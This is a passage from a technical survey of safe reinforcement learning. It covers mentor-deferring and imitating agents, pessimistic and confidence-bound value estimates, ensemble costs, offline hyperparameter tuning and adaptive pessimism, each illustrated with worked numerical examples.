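The theorem also doesn't rule out the mentor causing E when the agent hands over control. In the coin example, let E be the moment an observer becomes 99 per cent sure that the tosses favour heads. A mentor acting alone would rarely cause this, but with the agent it happens with probability 1 at every β. This is consistent with the theorem because, at a high β, the mentor probably makes the decisive toss after the agent has pushed the tally close to the threshold. The mentor therefore has to be safe in situations the agent creates, as well as in those the mentor would have reached alone.

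### Copying only what every plausible model allows

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same caution to the mentor's choices. Its agent needs no rewards or world-models. Instead, it ranks models of the mentor by weight, and each model gives a probability for every action. The agent considers only the models whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

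| Weight of mentor model | Probability of action x | Probability of action y |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With α = 0.1, all three models count, so the agent takes x with probability 0.2 and y with probability 0.4, and asks with probability 0.4. With α = 0.2, the model with 10 per cent of the weight drops out. The minima are then 0.5 and 0.4, and the agent asks with probability 0.1. If the discarded model was the right one, the agent takes x with probability at least 0.5, although the mentor would take it with probability 0.2.

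As long as the true model is one of those that count, the agent never takes an action on its own more often than the mentor would. With probability θ, the agent asks the mentor, who then chooses, and this adds θ times the mentor's own probability of each action. An action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the mentor always chose. In the table, θ is 0.4. If the mentor actually picks x and y equally often, the combined probabilities are 0.4 for x and 0.6 for y, within the limit of 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7.

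Cohen and colleagues prove that a true model with prior weight w counts at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. They also limit the questions. The expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

number of actions × (24/w + 12)/α³

When θ is high, the plausible models disagree, so each answer from the mentor reduces the weight on the wrong ones. In ordinary prediction, where every outcome is visible, this limits the total squared disagreement. Here the agent sees the mentor's choice only with probability θ, so the limit applies to the total of θ cubed.

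By another theorem, events that are extremely unlikely under the mentor stay unlikely under the agent, provided that the environment doesn't react to which of the two chose an action. But the bound is very weak. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, it is informative over 1,000 steps only for events whose probability under the mentor is below about 1 in 10^730,000. The limit of 1 + θ per step is tighter over that period, since even 1,000 doublings multiply a probability by only about 10^301.

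The experimental evidence is more encouraging. In a simulated travel agency, the mentor recommends restaurants to three clients by setting four yes-or-no features. A client quits if there is strong evidence that the recommendations don't follow the mix that client prefers. The agent considered about half a million models of the mentor. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client quit, and the agent asked the mentor about 487 times per run on average. Only three steps in eight involve a client request, so it asked for help with about 4 per cent of requests. However, the task was small, and the agent's models included the true mentor.

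Earlier experiments used rougher signs of uncertainty and environments that restart. According to Cohen and colleagues, Menda and colleagues (2019) made an agent more robust by having it defer to the mentor when several imitators disagreed. Hoque and colleagues (2021) had the agent start asking when its predicted error rose above one threshold and stop only when the error fell below a lower one. The agent asked more questions this way but interrupted the mentor less often.

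### A mentor who has been lucky so far

The pessimistic agent uses a low estimate of the value of outcomes, while the imitating agent uses a low estimate of how often the mentor would take an action. Only the pessimistic agent's estimate gives any protection against a lucky mentor. The imitating agent ignores rewards, like Wang and Taylor's classifier, so if the mentor always takes B, the agent learns to take B without asking the mentor.

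How well the pessimistic agent does depends on β. After three wins in three trials, the model with a win probability of 0.1 has 0.1 per cent of the weight. With β = 0.9, the agent discards that model, values B at 10 and chooses B. With β = 0.999, the agent keeps all three models and stays with A.

A lucky streak can mislead the agent, but the error need not last. The agent's own trials of B update the same world-models as the mentor's trials do, much as in Price and Boutilier's pooled record.

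Rare disasters are harder to guard against. Suppose the mentor has walked across a frozen lake ten times, with a 1 per cent chance each time that the ice breaks. There is a 90 per cent chance that all ten crossings went well. The theorem on unprecedented events doesn't rule out the agent crossing too, because it defines an event by the history and the chosen action, not by how the environment responds. The agent stays off the ice only if one of the models it has kept predicts a high enough risk and another plan looks better. The imitating agent will cross about as often as the mentor.

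### Mistakes that cannot be undone

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents that can cause irreparable harm with one mistake. At each step the agent has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and it tries to keep the product of these chances close to the mentor's. It never observes the chances and learns only from the mentor's answers.

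They first prove that without further assumptions, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof treats situations as points on a line divided into sections. Each section has its own safe action, and an answer in one gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks at most 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. Each adds a risk of only about 1 in 40,000 on average, but together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

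The positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. It also assumes "local generalization", meaning that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

The algorithm uses a standard prediction method to propose an action. The agent follows the proposal if it has a record of the mentor choosing that action in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The prediction method limits how many wrong actions the agent takes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total extra risk and the share of steps on which it asks both approach zero.

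In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this result to rewards. They prove that the agent's average reward per step approaches that of a mentor who starts in the same state and acts throughout. The agent never sees the chances of catastrophe, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the safety guarantee holds for every possible set of chances at once. They then choose a set that reflects the environment's transition probabilities, which turns the safety guarantee into one about reward.

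Plaut and colleagues object that reward guarantees like Cohen and Hutter's disregard earlier errors. If one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, an agent that has taken the second still meets the guarantee, because it does as well as anyone could from there. The objection is correct, because Cohen and Hutter compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position. Their theorem on unprecedented events can rule out some of these errors, but only if β is high enough.

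Neither of the newer results protects against a lucky mentor, because both measure the agent against the mentor, and the agent receives no rewards to learn from. Plaut and colleagues respond that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to go ahead without one.

### Computation, questions and missing models

Cohen and Hutter give an approximate algorithm for their agent, but it searches every sequence of actions and results until discounting makes later rewards negligible. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, that is 230 steps. Even with only two actions and two possible results per step, there are about 10^138 sequences. They accept that the design is practical only with very simple lists of models, and hope that approximations will preserve its properties.

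The 2024 algorithm by Plaut and colleagues avoids Bayesian inference for this reason, but it has a similar problem because it maintains a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of the mentor's class. For a million steps, situations described by one number, and a class with a complexity (VC dimension) of 10, the approximation could contain 10^56 policies. Plaut and colleagues leave a faster version as an open question.

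The guarantees also allow the agent to ask many questions. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the imitating agent could ask half the time for 39 trillion steps without exceeding its bound. In the travel agency, the agent asked only about 487 times, but the bound is about 2 × 10^50 if all models start with equal weight. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, to raise the weight of the true model before the agent takes over. If each of the mentor's choices ruled out half of the remaining weight, 20 choices would raise a weight of one in a million to about one half. In the worst case, each choice rules out only one model, so letting the mentor go first helps little.

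The algorithm by Plaut and colleagues asks a number of questions that grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, it asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n = 1 and 530,000 when n = 10.

All these designs assume that the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. Suppose the pessimistic agent's list contains only win probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 for B. Its worst case for B is then never below 10, so it always takes B, even though B is really worth 2. More losses only make it more certain that the probability is 0.5, and a higher β doesn't help. An imitating agent has the same weakness. If all its models are wrong but make the same predictions, its probability of asking is zero.

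Cohen and Hutter include every environment that a program could simulate, which makes the assumption mild but the calculation intractable. Cohen and colleagues concede that a computer model of a mentor will never match the real one exactly. They think it plausible that a close approximation would be enough, but have not proved it.

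## What the bounds cost in computation and tuning

Price and Boutilier's confidence test takes little computation compared with Cohen and Hutter's agent, but someone has to choose the width of its margin. A wide margin rejects good options as well as lucky ones.

### Three more sums per backup

For each action, an ordinary Bellman backup sums the values of the possible next states, weighted by probability. The augmented backup adds one such sum for the mentor. The confidence test adds two more, for the variances of the learner's best action and the mentor's action. With four actions, the learner computes seven sums instead of four, an increase of 75 per cent. With twenty actions, it computes 23 instead of 20, an increase of 15 per cent.

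The learner also has to store the mentor's transition counts. In a 25 × 25 grid with four actions and nine possible next states, the learner's own models need 22,500 counts and the mentor model adds 5,625. The test needs no further storage, because the learner calculates the variances from the same counts.

A learner that watches a mentor also runs more backups, because it runs a batch after each of the mentor's steps as well as its own. Price and Boutilier generally set the number of backups in a batch to about the length of the best path, which was 133 steps in their large maze. If the mentor moves as often as the learner, the learner runs twice as many backups, each taking 1.75 times as long, so every step takes 3.5 times as much computation. The imitating learner needed about 20,000 steps in that maze, which is as much computation as 70,000 of the control's steps. The control needed 150,000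 or 200,000, so imitation still saved at least half the computation.

A full Bayesian calculation would take far more computation. It has no simple formula, so it would need sampling, which Price and Boutilier avoided for simplicity. A sampling method might draw 1,000 sets of transition probabilities and compute the action's value under each. That takes 1,000 sums, while the test takes one for the variance. To include uncertainty about later states too, the learner would have to solve the whole task for every draw.

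### The price of an ensemble

Measuring uncertainty by the disagreement between value networks requires training and running several of them. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* first tried taking the lowest of N estimates. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean for N = 2, 1.6 for N = 10, 2.3 for N = 50 and 3.0 for N = 500.

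The number of networks therefore sets the width of the margin, and the number needed grows quickly as the margin widens. By the same formula, a margin of five standard deviations, which Price and Boutilier got by setting c to 5, would take about two million networks. Soffair and Katz instead subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, which they can increase without adding networks.

On the Hopper tasks, in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop from recorded data, the plain ensemble needed 200 to 500 networks. The paper found that the networks tended to respond in the same way to small changes in an action, so they could agree even about actions missing from the data. The diversified version penalises this similarity during training and needed fewer than 50 networks. The paper measured these costs on one of the Hopper tasks, using a single graphics card:

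| Method | Seconds per 1,000 updates | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actor-critic method | 21.4 | 1.3 GB |
| Diversified ensemble | 30.8 | 1.8 GB |
| Conservative Q-learning | 38.2 | 1.4 GB |
| Plain ensemble of 500 networks | 44.1 | 5.1 GB |

The ordinary method has two value networks. Using 500 only doubled the running time, because the graphics card can evaluate them in parallel, but it took four times as much memory.

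More recent results suggest that a large ensemble is often unnecessary. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) compared ten earlier methods on nine datasets. No method did well on all of them. The two strongest overall were implicit Q-learning and ReBRAC, which keeps the learner's actions close to those in the data. Both use only two value networks.

Jackson and colleagues also found that running time depends heavily on the code. A million updates of conservative Q-learning took 204 minutes with one existing library and 10 minutes with theirs. In their code, implicit Q-learning took 4 minutes, ReBRAC 7, the plain ensemble 8 and the diversified ensemble 21. Even the slowest of these takes little time compared with collecting more data from a robot or a hospital.

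### How many observations each width requires

Suppose now that option B pays 20 half the time, so it is worth 10 and the learner should prefer it to A. The learner starts with prior counts of one win and one loss, and the mentor wins exactly half of its n trials. The estimated value of B is then 10, with a standard deviation of

20 × √(0.25 / (n + 3)) = 10 / √(n + 3)

B passes the confidence test when its lower bound reaches A's value of 5:

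10 − 10c / √(n + 3) ≥ 5, which gives n ≥ 4c² − 3

With c = 1 this requires one trial, but an even split of wins and losses takes at least two. With c = 5 it requires 97 trials, so B passes after 98, the next even number. Hoeffding's margin at 95 per cent confidence, 20 × √(ln 20 / (2n)), again falls below 5 after 24 trials.

Because there are only two outcomes, the learner can also calculate the exact chance that B is worth less than A, meaning that B's win probability is below 0.25. That chance is 7.1 per cent after six trials and 4.9 per cent after eight, so an exact rule at 95 per cent confidence accepts B after eight. The next table compares these figures with the risk of accepting the original B, which wins only one time in ten.

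| Rule | Trials before the good B passes | Chance of accepting the original B after three trials |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, c = 1 | 2 | 2.8% |
| Exact Dirichlet, 95% | 8 | 0.1% |
| Dirichlet, c = 2 | 14 | 0.1% |
| Hoeffding, 95% | 24 | 0.1% |
| Dirichlet, c = 5 | 98 | 0% |

Most of the 98 trials are needed only because Chebyshev's inequality is loose. The exact rule gives similar confidence with less than a tenth of the data, but it is this simple only because B has two outcomes. With many possible next states, the learner would need sampling. A bound that is easy to compute can therefore be a poor choice when observations are scarce.

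The low risk for c = 1 after three trials also somewhat understates the danger of this setting. It first accepts the good B after two trials, when a single win is enough for B to pass. The original B gets at least one win in those two trials 19 per cent of the time, and if the mentor then leaves, the error can be permanent.

Even so, c = 1 may be the better setting. After two trials, a learner using c = 1 rejects the good B 25 per cent of the time, forgoing 5 each time, and accepts the original B 19 per cent of the time, losing 3 each time. With c = 5, the learner always rejects B. If the learner cannot gather more evidence, it does better on average with c = 1 whenever the chance that B is the good version exceeds 13 per cent. The best width therefore depends on how often a mentor's unfamiliar options turn out to be good, which the learner may not know.

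### Bounds that use the variance

Hoeffding's inequality treats every payoff between 0 and 20 as if it might vary as widely as that range allows. An empirical Bernstein bound instead uses the variance in the data. In one standard form, for payoffs between a and b with sample variance v, its margin is

√(2v ln(2/δ) / n) + 7(b − a) ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The first term depends on the observed variance. The second covers the risk that the sample understates the true variance, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

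The empirical Bernstein bound helps if payoffs usually stay close to their average. Suppose an option's payoffs can range from 0 to 20, with an average of 6 and a sample variance of 1. At 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's bound needs 600 observations to place the option above A, while the empirical Bernstein bound needs 213. For the good version of B, the empirical Bernstein bound needs 86 observations instead of 24, because payoffs of 0 and 20 in equal numbers have the largest variance that the range permits.

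The second term also protects against overestimating value from a few lucky outcomes. After three wins in three trials, the sample variance is zero, so the first term is zero and the second term, 86, provides the entire margin.

### Many bounds at once

A learner that needs thousands of bounds to hold at once must divide the total failure probability among them, as it would with several mentors. In a 25 × 25 grid, a learner with four actions and one mentor has five bounds per cell, or 3,125 in total. To keep the chance of any failure to at most 5 per cent, it can allow each bound a failure probability of 0.0016 per cent.

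With Hoeffding's inequality, this raises the number of trials needed for the good B from 24 to 90. The increase is moderate because the required number of trials grows with the logarithm of the number of bounds. With Chebyshev's inequality, it grows in direct proportion to the number of bounds. The learner would need c = 250, and the good B would pass only after about 250,000 trials.

Price and Boutilier make no such correction in their confidence test. Their c of 5 gives reasonable protection at a single state, but it does not guarantee that every bound holds in a large environment. The learner may not need that guarantee, since an error in a state far from any useful route does little harm.

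### Choosing a margin without trials

A learner that can act can try several values of c and keep the one that earns most. This test isn't possible with only recorded data, and the learner's own value estimates are a poor substitute. After one win in three trials of the original B, a learner with c = 0 values the choice at 8, while one with c = 1 values it at 5. Someone who picks the setting with the higher estimate will choose c = 0, which removes the protection, and the learner will take an option worth 2.

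*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) still selects policies this way. It trained policies to decide how long buses should wait at stops, using records of buses that ran without such control, and ranked the policies by the average estimate from their value networks. Four of the policies kept buses more evenly spaced than a comparison method trained online. The ranking can therefore be useful, but it is risky when the candidates differ in how strongly they penalise uncertainty.

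Many researchers have avoided the problem by testing their candidates in the real environment, or in a simulator, and reporting the best. Jackson and colleagues describe this tuning as extensive and often undocumented. It gives the learner information that a truly offline learner would lack. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021) point out that testing every setting live takes one evaluation per setting. They asked whether methods would rank differently if the number of evaluations allowed were changed. According to Jackson and colleagues, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found behaviour cloning particularly effective when that number was small.

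Published scores for the same method can differ widely. On the Hopper data from a mediocre policy, the diversified-ensemble paper lists conservative Q-learning at 86.6 in the original work and 61.9 in its own attempt to reproduce it, while Jackson and colleagues report 7.6. On this scale, 0 is the score of random behaviour and 100 that of an expert. The runs used different code and probably different settings and versions of the data, so the spread does not isolate the effect of the margin. Given this spread, a new user can predict little about their own score from the choice of method alone.

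### Lucky policies in live tests

Jackson and colleagues propose a test that counts every live evaluation. They train 20 policies with randomly chosen settings, draw eight of them, and let a bandit algorithm decide which to run next, one episode at a time. After each run, they record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. They repeat this 500 times and plot the result against the number of runs.

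More testing sometimes led to a worse choice. On the same Hopper data, some ReBRAC policies, which Jackson and colleagues call "distractor policies", had a lower average return than others but a higher best return. As the bandit tried each policy once in the first round of tests, it became more likely to select a distractor. The resulting drop in performance was larger when there were more policies to choose from.

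The person or program tuning the learner can make the same error that the learner makes about its mentor. Suppose eight policies are each run once, in separate trials, and one always takes A while the other seven take the original B. The chance that at least one B policy scores 20 and looks best is 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if there were only one B policy. A lower confidence bound on each policy's return would reduce this risk but require more live runs and another choice of width.

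### Tuning from the log alone

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to choose settings without live tests. Their method TOReL uses a set of learned models of the environment to judge policies that other methods have trained:

1. It chooses settings for the models that make the sum of their prediction error and their disagreement small. If the models make large errors but hardly disagree, they are overconfident. For methods that plan with such models, it also tries to keep the two parts roughly equal.
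2. It trains a policy with each candidate setting of the offline learning method.
3. It runs each policy in the learned models and takes the median of the returns.
4. It selects the setting with the highest median.

The predicted returns had a strong, statistically significant correlation with the true ones in 18 of 28 tuning tasks. Fellows and colleagues also tested four older evaluation methods on ten of those tasks. Their own method's predictions correlated this well in six of the ten. Fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a fixed policy's value from recorded data, reached that level in four, and the other three methods in at most one each.

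They also measured how much live testing a bandit algorithm needed to match their choice of settings for ReBRAC. It needed 16,000 samples on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, and 36,000 on Hopper. If a sample is one step, that is at least 16 and 36 trial runs, since a run in either task lasts at most 1,000 steps. On two tasks with a robotic hand, the bandit needed 7,700 and 5,000 samples. On a walking task, it did not match their choice within the testing budget.

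These savings are useful where a bad trial could injure someone or break a machine. But the correlation was not both strong and significant in the other ten tasks, and a user with only a log cannot check directly which kind of task they have. The comparison of settings also has no error bars, because it took about 2,000 training runs and repeating them would have taken too much computation.

A companion method, SOReL, trains a policy and predicts the policy's return. Its average prediction error was 120 on HalfCheetah and 70 on Hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for fitted Q-evaluation. The HalfCheetah figure for SOReL excludes small data sets for which the method's own checks showed that its uncertainty estimates were unreliable. SOReL tended to underestimate returns, while fitted Q-evaluation often overestimated them.

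The median makes the method more cautious, and it can also undervalue an option. A policy that takes the original B once has a median return of 0, so the method would correctly rank A higher. But an option that gives a reward of 20 with probability 0.4 also has a median return of 0, although its mean return is 8. The problem fades in longer tasks. Over a hundred such choices, the median total is 800, the same as the mean.

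### What excess caution costs

The diversified ensemble's results give some idea of how many opportunities a cautious learner can miss. Unlike conservative Q-learning, the ensemble can choose an action that is rare in the log if its networks all assign it a high value. The table averages the paper's scores over three simulated movement tasks.

| Source of the log | Behaviour cloning | Conservative Q-learning | Diversified ensemble |
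|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 2.4 | 14.0 | 23.4 |
| Mediocre policy | 56.1 | 62.8 | 86.7 |
| Expert policy | 102.7 | 104.4 | 110.7 |

Staying close to the log does little harm when the data come from an expert, because the log already contains good behaviour. With data from a mediocre policy, conservative Q-learning scored 24 points lower than the ensemble. In the same paper, the ensemble chose actions from a wider range around the recorded ones, which supports the view that conservative Q-learning was too restrictive. But the two methods differ in other ways, so excess caution may not explain the whole gap. The simulations also have little randomness, so the table shows the harm from caution but not its benefit when recorded outcomes are lucky.

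The plain ensemble scored only 9.5 on one of the smallest data sets, which contained 5,000 steps of people turning a pen with a robotic hand. Behaviour cloning scored 25.8 and the diversified version 52.1. The paper attributes the plain ensemble's low score partly to the lack of data. With so few records, a pessimistic learner can do worse than one that copies the mentor.

### Adjusting the margin while learning

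Caution also keeps a learner that can act from gathering information. Suppose the learner will choose between A and B 1,000 times, and 24 trials are enough to show which version of B it has. If B is the original version, the trials lose 24 × 3 = 72. If B is the good version, switching to it gains about 5,000. The test is worthwhile if the chance of the good version is above 1.4 per cent and no single trial can do lasting harm.

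*Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) studies learners that keep collecting experience. These learners often take the lower of two value estimates as a safeguard, but the resulting underestimates can discourage useful exploration. Cetin and Celiktutan ran simple variants of a standard method ten times and compared predicted with actual returns. The error varied between tasks, between stages of training and even between runs that differed only in their random numbers, so they concluded that no fixed penalty could suit all of these cases.

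Their method adjusts the penalty during training. It trains several value networks and uses

penalised value = average estimate − β × average difference between two networks

If two networks estimate 8 and 4, the average is 6 and the difference is 4. With β = 0.5 the penalised value is 4, the same as taking the lower estimate. With β = 0.25 it is 5.

To set β, the learner compares two estimates for each stored action. The first is the network's current estimate of the action's value, and the second is the reward that followed plus the discounted, penalised value of the next action the policy would now choose. The learner raises β if the second estimate is higher on average and reduces it if the second is lower. It already calculates this difference to train its networks, so adjusting β adds almost no computation.

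Cetin and Celiktutan also use an optimistic estimate early in training, so that the learner visits states where its networks disagree. They gradually remove this optimism, a process they call pessimism annealing. On a simulated humanoid, their learner reached a score of 5,000 in under 100,000 steps, more than nine times as fast as the standard method. The whole system produced this speed-up, so it doesn't measure the benefit of adjusting β alone.

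The adjustment can also miss errors caused by lucky records. It assumes that the networks estimate stored actions correctly on average, so it can detect errors that arise when the policy seeks out high estimates. If the learner has three trials of B with one win, both sides of the comparison can reflect the same average of 6.67, so the difference is zero and β does not rise. A learner that keeps acting can correct this error with more trials of B, but an offline learner would still need a margin based on the number of observations.

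An offline learner can become less cautious after deployment if its policy takes new results into account. The policies that Fellows and colleagues train with SOReL can use the whole history of the current task, because they learn to act in many models that fit the log. In the running example, such a policy could try B a few times and return to A after a series of losses. Fellows and colleagues switched off this memory for their comparison with fitted Q-evaluation, so those results do not measure how much adapting helps.
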